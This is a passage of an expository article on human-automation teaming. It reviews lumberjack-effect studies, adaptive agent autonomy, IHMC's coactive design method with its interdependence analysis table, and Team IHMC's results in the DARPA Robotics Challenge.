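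In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied automation failures in a simulated air traffic control task. Half of the 204 students used lower-degree automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to judge which pairs would come too close. The other half used higher-degree automation, which resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft higher. Both kinds missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the lower-degree automation resolved the missed conflicts faster.

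This fits the lumberjack effect, but other differences between the groups could have helped the students with less automation respond sooner. The lower degree of automation coloured aircraft on the map the students were watching, while the higher degree reported its actions in a log on a second screen. The students who had to judge highlighted pairs also got more practice at finding conflicts.

### Licensed crews in nuclear control rooms

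Students who have just learned a game may not behave like professionals who have run a plant for years. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and those four had mixed results. Higher automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, made no difference for air traffic controllers, and made it worse in one of the two studies of military personnel.

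Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators. In a full-scale power plant simulator, crews carried out realistic procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerized procedure system. Their awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they dealt with failures.

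Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the procedure system never failed. The failures were in the plant, for instance when a valve did not close. There is no reason to expect a working procedure system to make people worse at handling plant faults, and it might well make them better.

They also disputed the measure of awareness. Operators had to say which readings were most important at a given moment, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. Finally, the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. When the automation did more, they reported more difficulty from being out of touch with the process.

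Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation of their work on nuclear control rooms. They said that other experiments at the same laboratory had used very similar methods and found the expected effects, and that the awareness measure had responded to differences between scenarios. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they answered Wickens and colleagues directly and stood by their sceptical conclusions.

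The objection about failures seems right to me only if the lumberjack effect is about the automation itself breaking down, as Wickens and colleagues define it.

On that definition, the nuclear experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which remains untested among experts. The definition also makes the effect of little use to an operator whose plant fails while the automation still works. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that there are too few realistic studies still holds.

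Levels of autonomy are much harder to rank in a real workplace than among four versions of an agent in a nine-room game. Their presentation describes one case. For an experiment in 1998, specialists had sorted six realistic plant scenarios by level of autonomy. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting against records of what the automatic devices had done, counting how many were active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over from them by hand. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they combined these figures.

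### An agent that changes its own level

If high autonomy helps at some moments and causes trouble at others, a machine might do better by changing its level as it works. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested this idea in a simulated office where a person and an agent sorted deliveries of books and documents from opposite sides of a counter. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so neither could do the job alone. Either could answer the doorbell when a new delivery came, but the person could see only part of the room and might not notice it.

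The experiment compared four fixed levels of autonomy with an adaptive agent. With no autonomy, an agent that ran out of books to sort would stop. With low autonomy, it would ask the person what to do. With moderate autonomy, it would suggest another job and wait for approval, and with high autonomy, it would start the other job. The adaptive agent switched between these levels according to fixed rules. For example, it brought the person a label if it was confident which one they needed, and asked if it was unsure.

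Fifty people took part, ten with each version, and each played three rounds of eight minutes. A shelved book or folder earned five points. The number of messages per round below comes from dividing the total for each version by its 30 rounds:

| Agent's autonomy | Average score | Questions and suggestions per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 0 |
| Low | 197 | 73 |
| Moderate | 203 | 38 |
| High | 211 | 5 |
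| Adaptive | 220 | 21 |

Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, but the differences in score were not significant, and their lead over teams with the high-autonomy agent was worth less than two books. Teams with either agent accepted significantly more deliveries than the rest, mainly because both agents could answer the door without asking. This benefit came from having high autonomy at the right moment, which the agent with fixed high autonomy also had.

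People also rated the adaptive agent the most intelligent on average, although only its lead over the agent with no autonomy was significant. They rated the moderate- and high-autonomy agents slightly more helpful than the adaptive one.

This is modest evidence for adjustable autonomy, which the critics regard as an incomplete answer. It also supports some of their claims about coordination. The low-autonomy agent asked a question about every seven seconds, and people responded to only 27% of them. Several said they had been too busy with their own work to notice. People also disliked suggestions to change what they were doing. One was already on the way to the door when the agent asked them to answer it. The adaptive agent asked less often than the low and moderate ones, so its higher score might be due as much to fewer interruptions as to a better choice of autonomy level.

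An adaptive system could also respond to how the operator feels, if it could tell when they were likely to miss something. Every three minutes, Griffiths and colleagues asked their students how they felt. Students who felt busier or more tired than usual went on to resolve fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed. Trust was a less reliable guide. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people responded more slowly after their trust in the automation had risen, but in the 2025 experiment, higher trust went with resolving more of the missed conflicts. A designer using trust to decide when the machine should hand back control would not know whether it should do so when trust rises or when it falls.

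### Separating autonomy from opacity

People in these experiments may do worse because the machine has taken over decisions that kept them involved, or because they cannot tell what it has decided. Giving some decisions back to people would address the first problem, while the second would require the machine to communicate better but not to give up any autonomy.

To separate them, an experiment has to vary autonomy and communication independently. Blocks World for Teams would suit this well. The researchers could run treatments 3 and 4 with the original agent, and run both again with an agent that also announces which colour it is after and which room it is heading for. That makes four conditions. If T is the average completion time, the important quantity is

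(T<sub>4, silent</sub> − T<sub>3, silent</sub>) − (T<sub>4, announcing</sub> − T<sub>3, announcing</sub>)

The first bracket is how much the extra autonomy delays the team when the agent is silent, and the second is the delay when the agent announces its actions. If opacity causes the delay, announcements should remove most of it, and the result will be well above zero. If the loss of decisions causes it, treatment 4 will be just as far behind with announcements as without them, and the result will be close to zero.

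The agent should also make an occasional mistake. Otherwise the experiment would show only how the team copes with routine work and could not test for the lumberjack effect. The agent would have to be equally reliable in all four conditions, because the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the automation conundrum.

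Completion time alone would not be enough. Johnson and colleagues describe two robots that finish a course in the same time, although one has twice the other's top speed. The faster robot must have lost time somewhere, perhaps by choosing a bad route, but the finishing times do not show where. In Blocks World, the researchers could pause the game and ask the person what the agent is carrying and where it will go next. The answers would show whether the person had taken in the announcements, and the office experiment suggests that people often would not.

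The experiment would also need many more games than the original. Johnson and colleagues reported that completion time varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, and gave 30 seconds as an example of the time lost to duplicated work. Suppose that 160 seconds is the standard deviation of a single game and that announcements would save 30 seconds in treatment 4 and none in treatment 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 900 people, each playing once in every condition. They would need far fewer if everyone played several times, or if they arranged the blocks so that every game was about equally hard. Counting duplicated trips and blocked doorways would also help, since these depend less on where the blocks happen to be.

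## How does coactive design work?

Coactive design is a method for working out what a robot and its operator need from each other. After a few games of Blocks World, it is obvious that the agent should announce which colour it is fetching. Choosing what to report is much harder for a robot that walks over rubble, opens doors and uses tools, because it could report hundreds of things and its operator would have no use for most of them. The IHMC group introduced the name in 2011, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) supplied the definitions, a model of the human-robot team and a worksheet.

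Coactive design was meant for engineers, who had received little practical help from research on teamwork. Most models of teamwork listed qualities of good teams, such as clear roles and effective communication, and left programmers to guess what a robot with those qualities would do.

### Dependence and interdependence

Capacity is everything a party needs to perform an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. For example, a robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is, find its way there, open the door and pick out the right can. It also needs enough battery charge and, if somebody wants the drink within 30 seconds, enough speed.

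A party is independent if it has all the capacity an activity requires in a given context, and dependent if it doesn't. The soda robot might be independent in a flat and dependent in a house with stairs. Both terms apply only to a stated activity and context, so they avoid the trouble that "semi-autonomous" caused for the robot cars in the Urban Challenge.

Dependence in this sense, like self-sufficiency, concerns what one party can do. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage the dependencies in their joint activity. Johnson and colleagues compare it to a train, in which the engine moves the wagon, the wagon provides room for cargo, and the coupling has to fit both and bear the load. The relationship exists only because of the joint activity. If nobody wanted the cargo moved, the engine could leave without the wagon.

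Some dependencies are hard, meaning the team cannot do the job without dealing with them, and others are soft, meaning they offer a chance to do it better. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain, or that they are running late, is responding to a soft dependency.

A party can therefore be independent and interdependent at once. A delivery robot that needs no help with its route can still benefit from being told that a road has flooded. As a machine becomes more capable, its hard dependencies disappear one by one, but its soft ones remain and may multiply, because it can use more kinds of information. Johnson and colleagues think that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft interdependence. They base this on observations from their own work and do not measure it, but it fits what players talked about in the second Blocks World experiment.

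Meeting one dependency often creates another. A guide dog can make up for a blind person's inability to see where to walk, but the person then has to tell the dog where to go. Giving commands can create a third dependency. If the dog stops at a kerb because a car is coming, the person needs some way to know that it has refused the command rather than missed it.

The flight computer created new dependencies for pilots in the same way. Coactive design treats such consequences as a normal part of any solution, so designers should look for them at the design stage.

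### Enough of each, and no more

To support an interdependent relationship, a designer has to give the parties ways to understand and influence each other. Johnson and colleagues sort these into three properties. Each has two halves, because for every party that sends a signal or gives an instruction, another has to receive it:

| Property | One half | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Showing others your relevant status, and what you know about the team, the task and the surroundings | Noticing and interpreting what others show |
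| Predictability | Acting so that others can rely on your actions when they plan | Taking others' likely actions into account in your own plans |
| Directability | Influencing what others do | Letting others influence what you do |

Directability includes commands, suggestions, warnings, and information that one party passes on because it will probably change what the other does. The 2004 challenges required only that people be able to direct machines. Under the later definition, machines can also direct people, as when a robot warns its operator about a loose stair.

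Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" for two properties that some robotics researchers distinguish. An action can match what an observer already expected, or it can let the observer work out the robot's goal. A robot arm that swings wide before reaching for a cup may surprise people at first but still make clear which cup it will pick up.

The designer should aim for enough of each property to support the relationships the team needs. Adding more can hurt, since a display that shows everything makes the important items hard to find. Increasing one property can also reduce another. If an operator can redirect a robot at any moment, the robot becomes harder to predict for someone working beside it.

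What counts as "enough" depends on the particular relationship. The inspector with the drone needs to know how much motor power remains because the drone will need help when it runs out. The drone could display the temperature of each motor just as easily, but it doesn't need to unless the inspector would do something different on seeing it. Johnson and colleagues apply the same test to common ground. Earlier definitions had limited common ground to what is "pertinent" without explaining how to tell what is. Johnson and colleagues say the relationships between the parties determine this.

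### From collaborative control to a two-way model

The team model grew out of a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Terrence Fong on what he called collaborative control. Fong's robot drove by itself, but when it could not make sense of what it saw, it asked a person a question such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

Earlier designs had mostly treated the robot as a box that took commands and sent back pictures. Fong's diagram showed perception and thinking as separate processes inside the robot, so a person could help with one of them while the robot carried on with the rest. Johnson and colleagues considered this one of the best existing models of collaboration between people and machines and extended it in three ways.

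The coactive model first changes Fong's model by including the person's internal processes as well as the robot's. In Fong's model, the person makes up for the robot's weaknesses, and help goes only from the person to the robot. In the coactive model, the robot can also help the person notice, interpret or decide. For instance, if the person is trying to judge a rock's height from a flat picture, Fong's robot might measure the rock and report that it is two centimetres lower than the robot's underside.

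The second change was to let either party help with any process, in any order. People often do this, for example by telling someone that a local shop has the book they want (help with sensing) or by holding a door open for them (help with acting). Learning about the book may change a person's plan or decision as easily as their perception, so the model does not assume that information passes through a fixed sequence of stages.

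The last change was to separate taskwork from teamwork. The model places a layer of observability, predictability and directability between the person and the robot. This layer is an interface in the broad sense of a boundary between two systems, and it shapes the robot's control software as much as the operator's screen. The parties on either side can work quite differently. In the published diagram, the robot senses, plans and acts, while the person has beliefs, desires and intentions. A designer could replace either of these inner models without changing the layer.

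That separation addresses the group's complaint that levels of autonomy mix taskwork with teamwork. It also affects the order of work. Engineers often build the robot first and design its screens afterwards, but if the robot's planning software cannot accept a correction halfway through a plan, adding a button to the screen will not make the robot directable.

### The interdependence analysis table

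The method has three processes, which designers repeat as the system develops. First, they identify possible relationships between the parties and what those relationships require. Next, they select and build mechanisms to meet those requirements. Finally, they evaluate how each new mechanism has changed everything else.

Designers do most of the first process in the interdependence analysis table. They break the job into tasks and subtasks in the leftmost columns, as engineers have long done in other kinds of task analysis. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires. One subtask may need several, such as sensing an object, recognizing it, deciding what to do with it and picking it up.

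The remaining columns set out different ways to divide the roles. Each alternative has a column for the performer, who does the main work, and one for every other party who might provide support. In a team of one robot and one person, the first alternative might have the robot performing and the person supporting, and the second might reverse these roles. Function allocation would only specify the performer. The supporter's column adds who could help, information Naikar found missing from levels of autonomy.

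Designers then colour each cell. The same four colours mean different things in the two kinds of column:

| Colour | Performer's column | Supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could help to do it more efficiently |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help, because the performer falls short |
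| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A robot that usually recognizes a coffee mug gets yellow as a performer. It gets orange if a load weighs more than the 50 pounds it can lift, and red if it has no way to open a door. A person who could point out the mug gets yellow as a supporter, and one who could carry some of the excess weight gets orange.

For a performer, the colours run from good to bad. For a supporter, green, yellow and orange show increasing need for help, and red means that no help is available. A supporter's colour also depends on the performer in the same row. A strong person gets orange beside a robot that cannot manage the load, and green beside one that can manage it but would be quicker with help.

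Once the table is full, designers look for patterns. They look for somebody who can supply capacity that a performer lacks or make up for a performer's unreliability. When two parties can both do something, designers look for ways that working together might be better than leaving it to one of them. A green performer beside a red supporter has to work alone, so designers know that this part must be dependable without help.

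### A robot and an obstacle

Fong's robot makes a good small example. It can drive and avoid obstacles, but it sometimes misjudges whether it could pass over or through one. In the table below, the middle row follows the analysis by Johnson and colleagues. The colours in the other two rows assume a person who is too far away to see the obstacle directly and who has no means of driving the robot:

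| Required capacity | Robot (performer) | Person (supporter) |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Green | Red |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive past it or over it | Green | Red |

The two yellow cells indicate a soft relationship. The robot can make the judgement alone, but could do so more reliably with a person's help. If the designer decides to support this relationship, the design must meet three requirements.

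The top row shows that the person has no view of their own, so the robot has to show them the obstacle before they can judge it. This is a requirement for observability. The person's judgement then has to affect what the robot does next, which is a requirement for directability. The person also has to be able to count on the robot to ask for help before it proceeds, which is a requirement for predictability.

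If the designer left the judgement to the robot, none of these requirements would arise. If the person drove by remote control instead, the robot's camera would become a hard requirement, because the person would depend on it constantly. The requirements depend on which relationships the designer decides to support, and the table leaves that decision open.

In the second process, the designer chooses a mechanism. Fong used a handheld computer that showed the person a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. This meets all three requirements, as would a voice call with live video or a screen on which the person draws a line around the rocks. A mechanism mainly has to meet the requirements, but a designer may also prefer one that serves several relationships. For example, people can use regular progress reports to see both how a job is going and when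 it has finished.

In the third process, designers ask what the new mechanism has changed. Like a blind person's guide dog, the handheld computer creates new dependencies for Fong's robot. The robot now depends on somebody to notice its question, and that person needs to know how long they have before the robot decides by itself. If the person is away, the robot wastes time waiting at every rock. A designer who goes back to the table with these dependencies might add a sound, a countdown or a way for the person to say that they are unavailable.

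A weakness of this example is that the robot asks for help only when it is uncertain, so the person cannot correct its confident mistakes. Suppose the robot misjudges 10 obstacles in every 100 and is uncertain about 6 of those. Even a person who always answers correctly can only reduce the mistakes to 4. To catch the rest, the person would need to see the robot's conclusions about obstacles it does not ask about, which requires more observability and more of the person's attention. The yellow cell records only how often the robot is right, not whether it is uncertain when it is wrong.

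### Footsteps as paths

The table's colours show where help is possible, but not the order of the steps or where in the work a person contributes. Later versions show both by tracing the ways of completing a task as paths through the table. Calvert, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions*, used one of these versions at IHMC for a humanoid robot that walks over rough ground such as piles of cinder blocks.

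Robots of this kind often pause for a long time between steps. The IHMC robot instead looks at the ground, plans three steps, takes one and looks again. The table lists the tasks and capacities on the left, with columns for reliability and time, and keeps the coloured columns for performer and supporter. To the right, it adds a column for each algorithm, sensor or part of the operator's screen that can supply a capacity. Dots show which component does what, and arrows join them into paths. In simplified form, it looks like this:

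| Required capacity | Automatic path | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | None | Click a position and a direction on a 3D view |
| Sense and model the wider terrain | Laser scanner and height map | |
| Plan a route for the body | Route planner | Reject the route and have the robot plan again |
| Sense and model the ground just ahead | Depth camera and software that finds flat areas | Tune the software's settings |
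| Plan the next three footsteps | Footstep planner | Reject the steps and have the robot plan again |
| Take a step | Walking controller | |

After the operator sets the goal, one path stays in the automatic column from start to finish. Three others leave the column, pass through the operator and return. The designer can quickly see that the operator can help correct a poor route before the robot starts to walk, but cannot help if the robot stumbles mid-step.

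Calvert and colleagues explain that a live 3D view of the robot, its sensor readings and its planned steps makes the robot observable. Previews of each plan, and the chance to approve or reject it, make the robot predictable and directable. The operator can also change the planner's settings during a review to get the robot through a difficult patch without abandoning the walk.

The times in the table help show how long a path takes. Finding the flat areas takes 0.08 seconds and planning three footsteps takes 0.11. The robot starts this work halfway through a 1.2-second leg swing, then spends 0.8 seconds shifting its weight before the next swing. That leaves about 1.2 seconds between the finished plan and the next step, very little time for a person to inspect three footsteps on rubble. If the operator reviews every plan, the robot will have to stop and wait.

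The designers made review the default and let the operator switch it off. With review off, the robot walks without pausing until it reaches the goal. In terms of levels of autonomy, switching review off raises the robot's level. The table gives the designer more detail, because it shows which paths the switch closes and which properties it leaves unchanged. The operator can still watch the robot and its plans, but can no longer reject a plan before the robot acts on it.

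IHMC has continued to adapt the method. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) includes charts of how an operator teaches a humanoid robot to walk up to an object or open a door. One column lists what the operator does, another lists what the robot and its screen do, and arrows show the dependencies.

In the chart for walking up to an object, two cells are red. The screen could not show a preview of the whole robot standing at its destination, and no tool calculated whether the robot could reach the object from there. The operator also had only a noisy scatter of points to show where tables and walls were. Because of these gaps, the operator could not be sure that the robot would arrive without hitting something and falling. The chart connects this risk to two missing features that developers could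 build.

These charts use the colours differently, however. Green, yellow, orange and red form a single range from "sufficient" to "not functional", with no separate meanings for performer and supporter. This makes the charts easier to read and suits a team that wants to find the weak parts of its system. But an orange cell no longer shows whether somebody else has to help, or whether anybody can. The arrows show some of that information, though they do not compare different ways to divide the roles.

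Calvert's (2026) dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, names coactive design as one of three foundations for IHMC's current robot software. It lists twenty desirable characteristics for such software, including the three properties of observability, predictability and directability, as well as speed, reliability and independence from external systems. Designers have to trade these aims against each other. For example, reviewing a footstep plan supports directability but takes time, which conflicts with the aim of speed.

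### What the method leaves to the designer

Coactive design starts from a task analysis that somebody else has to supply. The designer also needs a list of the team members and their abilities, and an idea of the conditions they will meet. If the analysis omits a step, the table will too. This matters most for new systems, because nobody has yet watched people work with them. However, using the table encourages designers to return to the analysis as they learn more.

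Tai (2021), an outside user of the method, built the table into a conventional engineering process in *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering* and tried it on a search and rescue case study. Tai found it effective because it made designers analyse the team's tasks early and in detail. A case study by one designer cannot show whether the resulting system would rescue more people, or whether another method of task analysis would have worked as well.

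The colours are also judgements, and two designers may disagree about them. Yellow covers both a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails every third time, and that difference can decide whether help is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong judgement about an obstacle leaves Fong's robot stuck and wastes 30 minutes, while answering a question takes the person 1 minute and always prevents the mistake. The robot would be yellow whether it was wrong 10% of the time or 2%. At 10%, each unaided judgement wastes 3 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. At 2%, the average loss is 0.6 minutes, so it should not.

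Tai suggested giving each capacity a specification to meet. "Find a casualty" would become something like "find 95% of casualties within ten minutes", and designers could then test a robot against it before choosing a colour. Such tests would settle many disagreements, but they require a working robot or a good simulation, and designers often have neither early in a project, when the table is most useful.

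Choosing a mechanism also takes skill, and Johnson and colleagues expect it to remain "more of an art than a science". The table may show that the operator needs to see an obstacle, but not whether to provide a photograph, a 3D model or a camera on a pole. Coactive design therefore involves the same loop of building and trying that the group had criticized in levels of autonomy. Its advantage is that designers know what each version has to provide and which other relationships to check after a change.

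The most serious gap is that Johnson and colleagues do not directly address the last of the ten challenges, which was to control the effort that coordination takes. They acknowledge the omission in a footnote and add that the analysis helps designers concentrate on the problems where improvements are likely to be worthwhile. That saves effort for the designers, but the challenge was about the effort of the people who will use the system.

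The table can make this problem worse because it reveals so many opportunities to help. Each yellow or green cell in a supporter's column is a reason to add another message, question or display. Even if each addition is sensible, together they may produce something like the low-autonomy agent in the office experiment, whose constant questions mostly got no reply. A designer could apply Tambe's rule to each relationship and keep only those whose expected benefit outweighs the burden of the message. This would require estimates of how often help is necessary and how burdensome an interruption is, and the table has no columns for either.

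### Turning the colours into scores

One variant of the table replaces the colours with numbers, from 3 for green down to 0 for red. People who cannot tell red from green can read the numbers, and Tai recommended looking into categories that do not rely on colour. Numbers are also easy to sort and store in a spreadsheet, but they make it tempting to add up a column and compare the totals.

Suppose a job requires four capacities, and a designer is choosing between two robots:

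| Required capacity | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | 3 | 2 |
| Walk to it | 3 | 2 |
| Grip it | 3 | 2 |
| Turn it | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** |

The totals are equal, but Robot A can never finish the job alone because it cannot turn the valve. If each 2 stands for a 90% success rate and the steps are independent, Robot B will finish about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Adding the scores is misleading because every step is necessary, so a strength in one row cannot make up for a complete lack of ability in another.

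The total also depends on how finely the designer divides the job. Fong's robot scores 3, 2 and 3 for its three capacities, which is 8 out of a possible 9, or 89%. If the designer divides driving into ten smaller capacities and the robot can do all of them, its score rises to 35 out of 36, or 97%, even though it is just as likely to misjudge a rock.

Totals are even less meaningful in a supporter's column, where a higher number does not mean more important help. A person who could suggest a slightly shorter route scores 3, while a person whose help the robot needs to lift its load scores 1. A designer who picked the team with the highest support total would favour optional help over essential help.

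Taking the lowest score in each performer's column would be an improvement, giving Robot A a 0 and Robot B a 2, but it would still rank the robots as if they worked alone. If an operator standing nearby can always turn the valve, Robot A and the operator will finish the job every time, with one handover at a moment they both expect. Robot B's operator would have to watch three steps and be ready to help with any of them.

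## Did coactive design help in the DARPA robot competitions?

IHMC tested coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a series of three competitions between 2013 and 2015. DARPA wanted robots that could work in disasters like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that IHMC came first or second each time. The records show that operators saved runs the robot could not have finished alone. It is harder to tell how much the design method contributed, because several rivals combined people and robots in much the same way, and IHMC had other strengths.

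### A competition in simulation

The first round, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of June 2013, took place entirely in software. Every team operated the same simulated humanoid, a robot called Atlas with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser rangefinder. Johnson and colleagues put the field at 26 teams from eight countries, while IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the team's final technical report, gives 22. There were three tasks:

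- walking through mud, over hills and across debris
- picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning a valve
- getting into a car, driving it past obstacles and getting out

Each team attempted five previously unseen versions of each task. It had 30 minutes for each attempt and could earn up to four points per attempt, for a maximum total of 60.

DARPA added a delay of at least half a second to all communication with the robot. It also limited how much data teams could send, saying this was to encourage autonomy. At the tightest setting, an operator had only 64 bits per second, about enough for one command telling a hand where to go. IHMC chose to accept a penalty for using more data if that let the operator and the robot work together.

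The top five teams finished as follows. A higher bandwidth score means that a team used less data:

| Team | Points | Falls | Bandwidth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 | 77 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 |
| NASA JPL, UC Santa Barbara and Caltech | 29 | 22 | 98 |

The penalty was small. Only three of the nine teams in the published results had a better bandwidth score than IHMC, partly because IHMC's engineers had compressed their messages heavily. For example, the robot sent laser measurements only when they changed the operator's map.

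### From a recording to an editable script

The hose task shows most clearly how the team's design changed. IHMC first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording the commands from a successful attempt as a script that the robot could replay. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check whether it had grasped the hose, and the script ran from start to finish without giving the operator a chance to check.

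The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement. The operator could now spot a bad grasp, but correcting it meant abandoning the attempt and recording a new script. In the final version, each command appeared on the screen as if the operator had just created it. The operator could change it, skip it, or go back and repeat an earlier one.

The first change added observability and predictability, and the second added directability. According to Johnson and colleagues, the interdependence analysis table showed that the robot could not verify its own grasp, which could make the original script fail. But the team still built that script and abandoned it only after many failures. The table seems to have been more useful here for explaining the problem than for preventing it.

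In the five competition runs of the hose task, the operator used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per run to check what was happening and corrected seven commands. Eight scripts still failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered each time by retrying, adjusting something or using another approach.

By a rough estimate, the team could have expected to complete only about one run in six without recovery. Eight failures in 50 is a rate of 16%, so if a run needs ten essential scripts that fail independently, the chance of a run with no failures is 0.84<sup>10</sup>, or about 17%. The true chance would probably have been lower, because the operator's corrections had already prevented some failures.

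Recovering from a failed script did not guarantee full marks. The team earned 19 of the 20 points available for the hose task, losing one in a run where the robot fell and ended up under the table. IHMC gives two accounts of what happened next. In its list of runs, the robot got up and finished, but in its discussion, a robot was stuck under the table until time ran out.

### Draggable objects and virtual arms

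The operator also had to tell the robot where the hose was, because the team had not programmed it to recognize one. The operator dragged a virtual hose through a 3D view of the robot's surroundings until it lined up with the camera picture and laser measurements. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to stand and how to reach.

The virtual hose also showed the robot's mistakes. If the robot misjudged its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back. Operators made 34 such adjustments in the five runs. The robot's hand hid the hose from its camera, so operators could see the grasp only by looking at the 3D view from another angle. They changed their viewpoint an average of 34 times per run.

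To move the robot's arm, the operator dragged a virtual copy of it, and software calculated the joint angles. The copy turned green if the real arm could reach the position and red if it could not. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands this way. For the other 1%, they controlled individual joints, which was much more laborious. Yet Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five runs without individual joint control.

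The joint controls were valuable because they gave the operator a way to continue when the usual method failed. A designer looking only at how often people used each control might have removed them to simplify the screen. But the estimate of three runs is the team's own judgement, and nobody repeated those runs without the controls.

### What the team automated, and what it left to people

IHMC gave some jobs entirely to the robot and others entirely to the operator. With a half-second delay, an operator could do almost nothing to stop a robot from losing its balance, so balance had to be fully automatic, and the team worked hard on its walking software. The team left recognizing the hose to the operator, who found it easy, so the engineers did not have to write recognition software that would have been less reliable.

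Walking combined the two. The operator chose a route, and the screen coloured each planned footstep by how risky it looked, based on its slope and distance from the previous step. The operator could then move a step or choose another route, while the robot balanced itself. The team scored all 20 points for walking, although the robot fell in one run and had to get up again.

Driving was the weakest task, with 13 points out of 20. In a 2014 essay on the "seven cardinal virtues" of human-machine teamwork, members of the group present leaving the driving to the operator as a design choice. But IHMC says the team had written two programs that mapped the road from camera images and chose how to steer. It ran out of time and had trouble with the simulator's physics, so it fell back on steering with the arrow keys of a keyboard.

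Leaving driving to a person may have been sensible anyway, since most of the lost points came from getting the robot into the car and ready to drive. But the team did not reach this decision simply by analysing who could do what, and accounts written after a success can make a design look more deliberate than it was.

One driving run also shows why it can be useful to have a second way to do a task. The car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The automatic routine for selecting reverse failed because the robot had been jolted out of position. The operator could see the cause and engaged reverse another way.

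### From simulation to hardware

In December 2013, IHMC took a real Atlas to the second round, the Trials in Miami. The robot had eight tasks, including opening doors, cutting a wall and closing valves. The connection alternated between a good one with a delay of a tenth of a second and a poor one with a delay of one second. Johnson reported that the team came second, competing against 16 others.

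Some of the information that operators had relied on in simulation was less accurate on the real robot. Its laser produced false points around the edges of objects, and its measurements of its own arm joints were slightly wrong. The team compensated by showing operators more raw data, including laser points that fell on the robot's own body. Operators could then see where an arm really was as well as where the robot calculated it to be. Jalaeian and colleagues later recommended this practice of showing a machine's interpretation beside independent evidence.

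The robot fell during the valve task. Its right knee was known to be weak, and the operators forgot to make it stand up from a crouch before walking. The screen made joint limits observable by using colours to warn when a joint was near the end of its range, but according to IHMC, the knee could collapse without reaching that limit, so the display missed the more important risk.

At the Finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, the robot had an hour to complete eight tasks. The team added computer vision and a microphone to help the operator locate objects and save time. It also gave the main operator a co-pilot and added two people to plan strategy. The co-pilot read from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice.

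On the first day, the robot completed seven tasks but fell twice. It first fell on a pile of cinder blocks, when it took a long step down and its ankle reached the end of its range. The team had special settings for such steps but did not realize that this one needed them. A checklist could not help because nobody had recognized the danger, but a warning from the robot might have, since its software had both the planned step and the ankle's limits. A software bug contributed to the second fall, on the stairs.

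On the second day, the team went more slowly and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, winning second place and a $1 million prize. In its own laboratory, the team had taken less than 40 minutes to complete all the tasks except driving.

### How different were the other teams?

If coactive design gave IHMC an advantage, IHMC should have combined people and robots differently from less successful teams. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues from the rival team WPI-CMU, compared teams at the Finals using video and the teams' own reports. Like IHMC, WPI-CMU used an Atlas robot.

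Researchers found that the leading Atlas teams used autonomy in much the same way. Operators pointed out objects, software planned the walking, people could adjust the footsteps, and the robot balanced by itself. No robot in the Finals was fully autonomous or fully under manual control.

Some journalists had expected the robots to be more autonomous. Atkeson and colleagues describe how a more autonomous robot would have responded to an instruction to turn "valve 204" anticlockwise by a full turn. It would have looked up the valve on a map, chosen a plan for that type of valve and adapted it. In the competition, a person usually showed the robot where the valve was, software worked out its exact position and size, and the robot followed a plan that engineers had written for that task.

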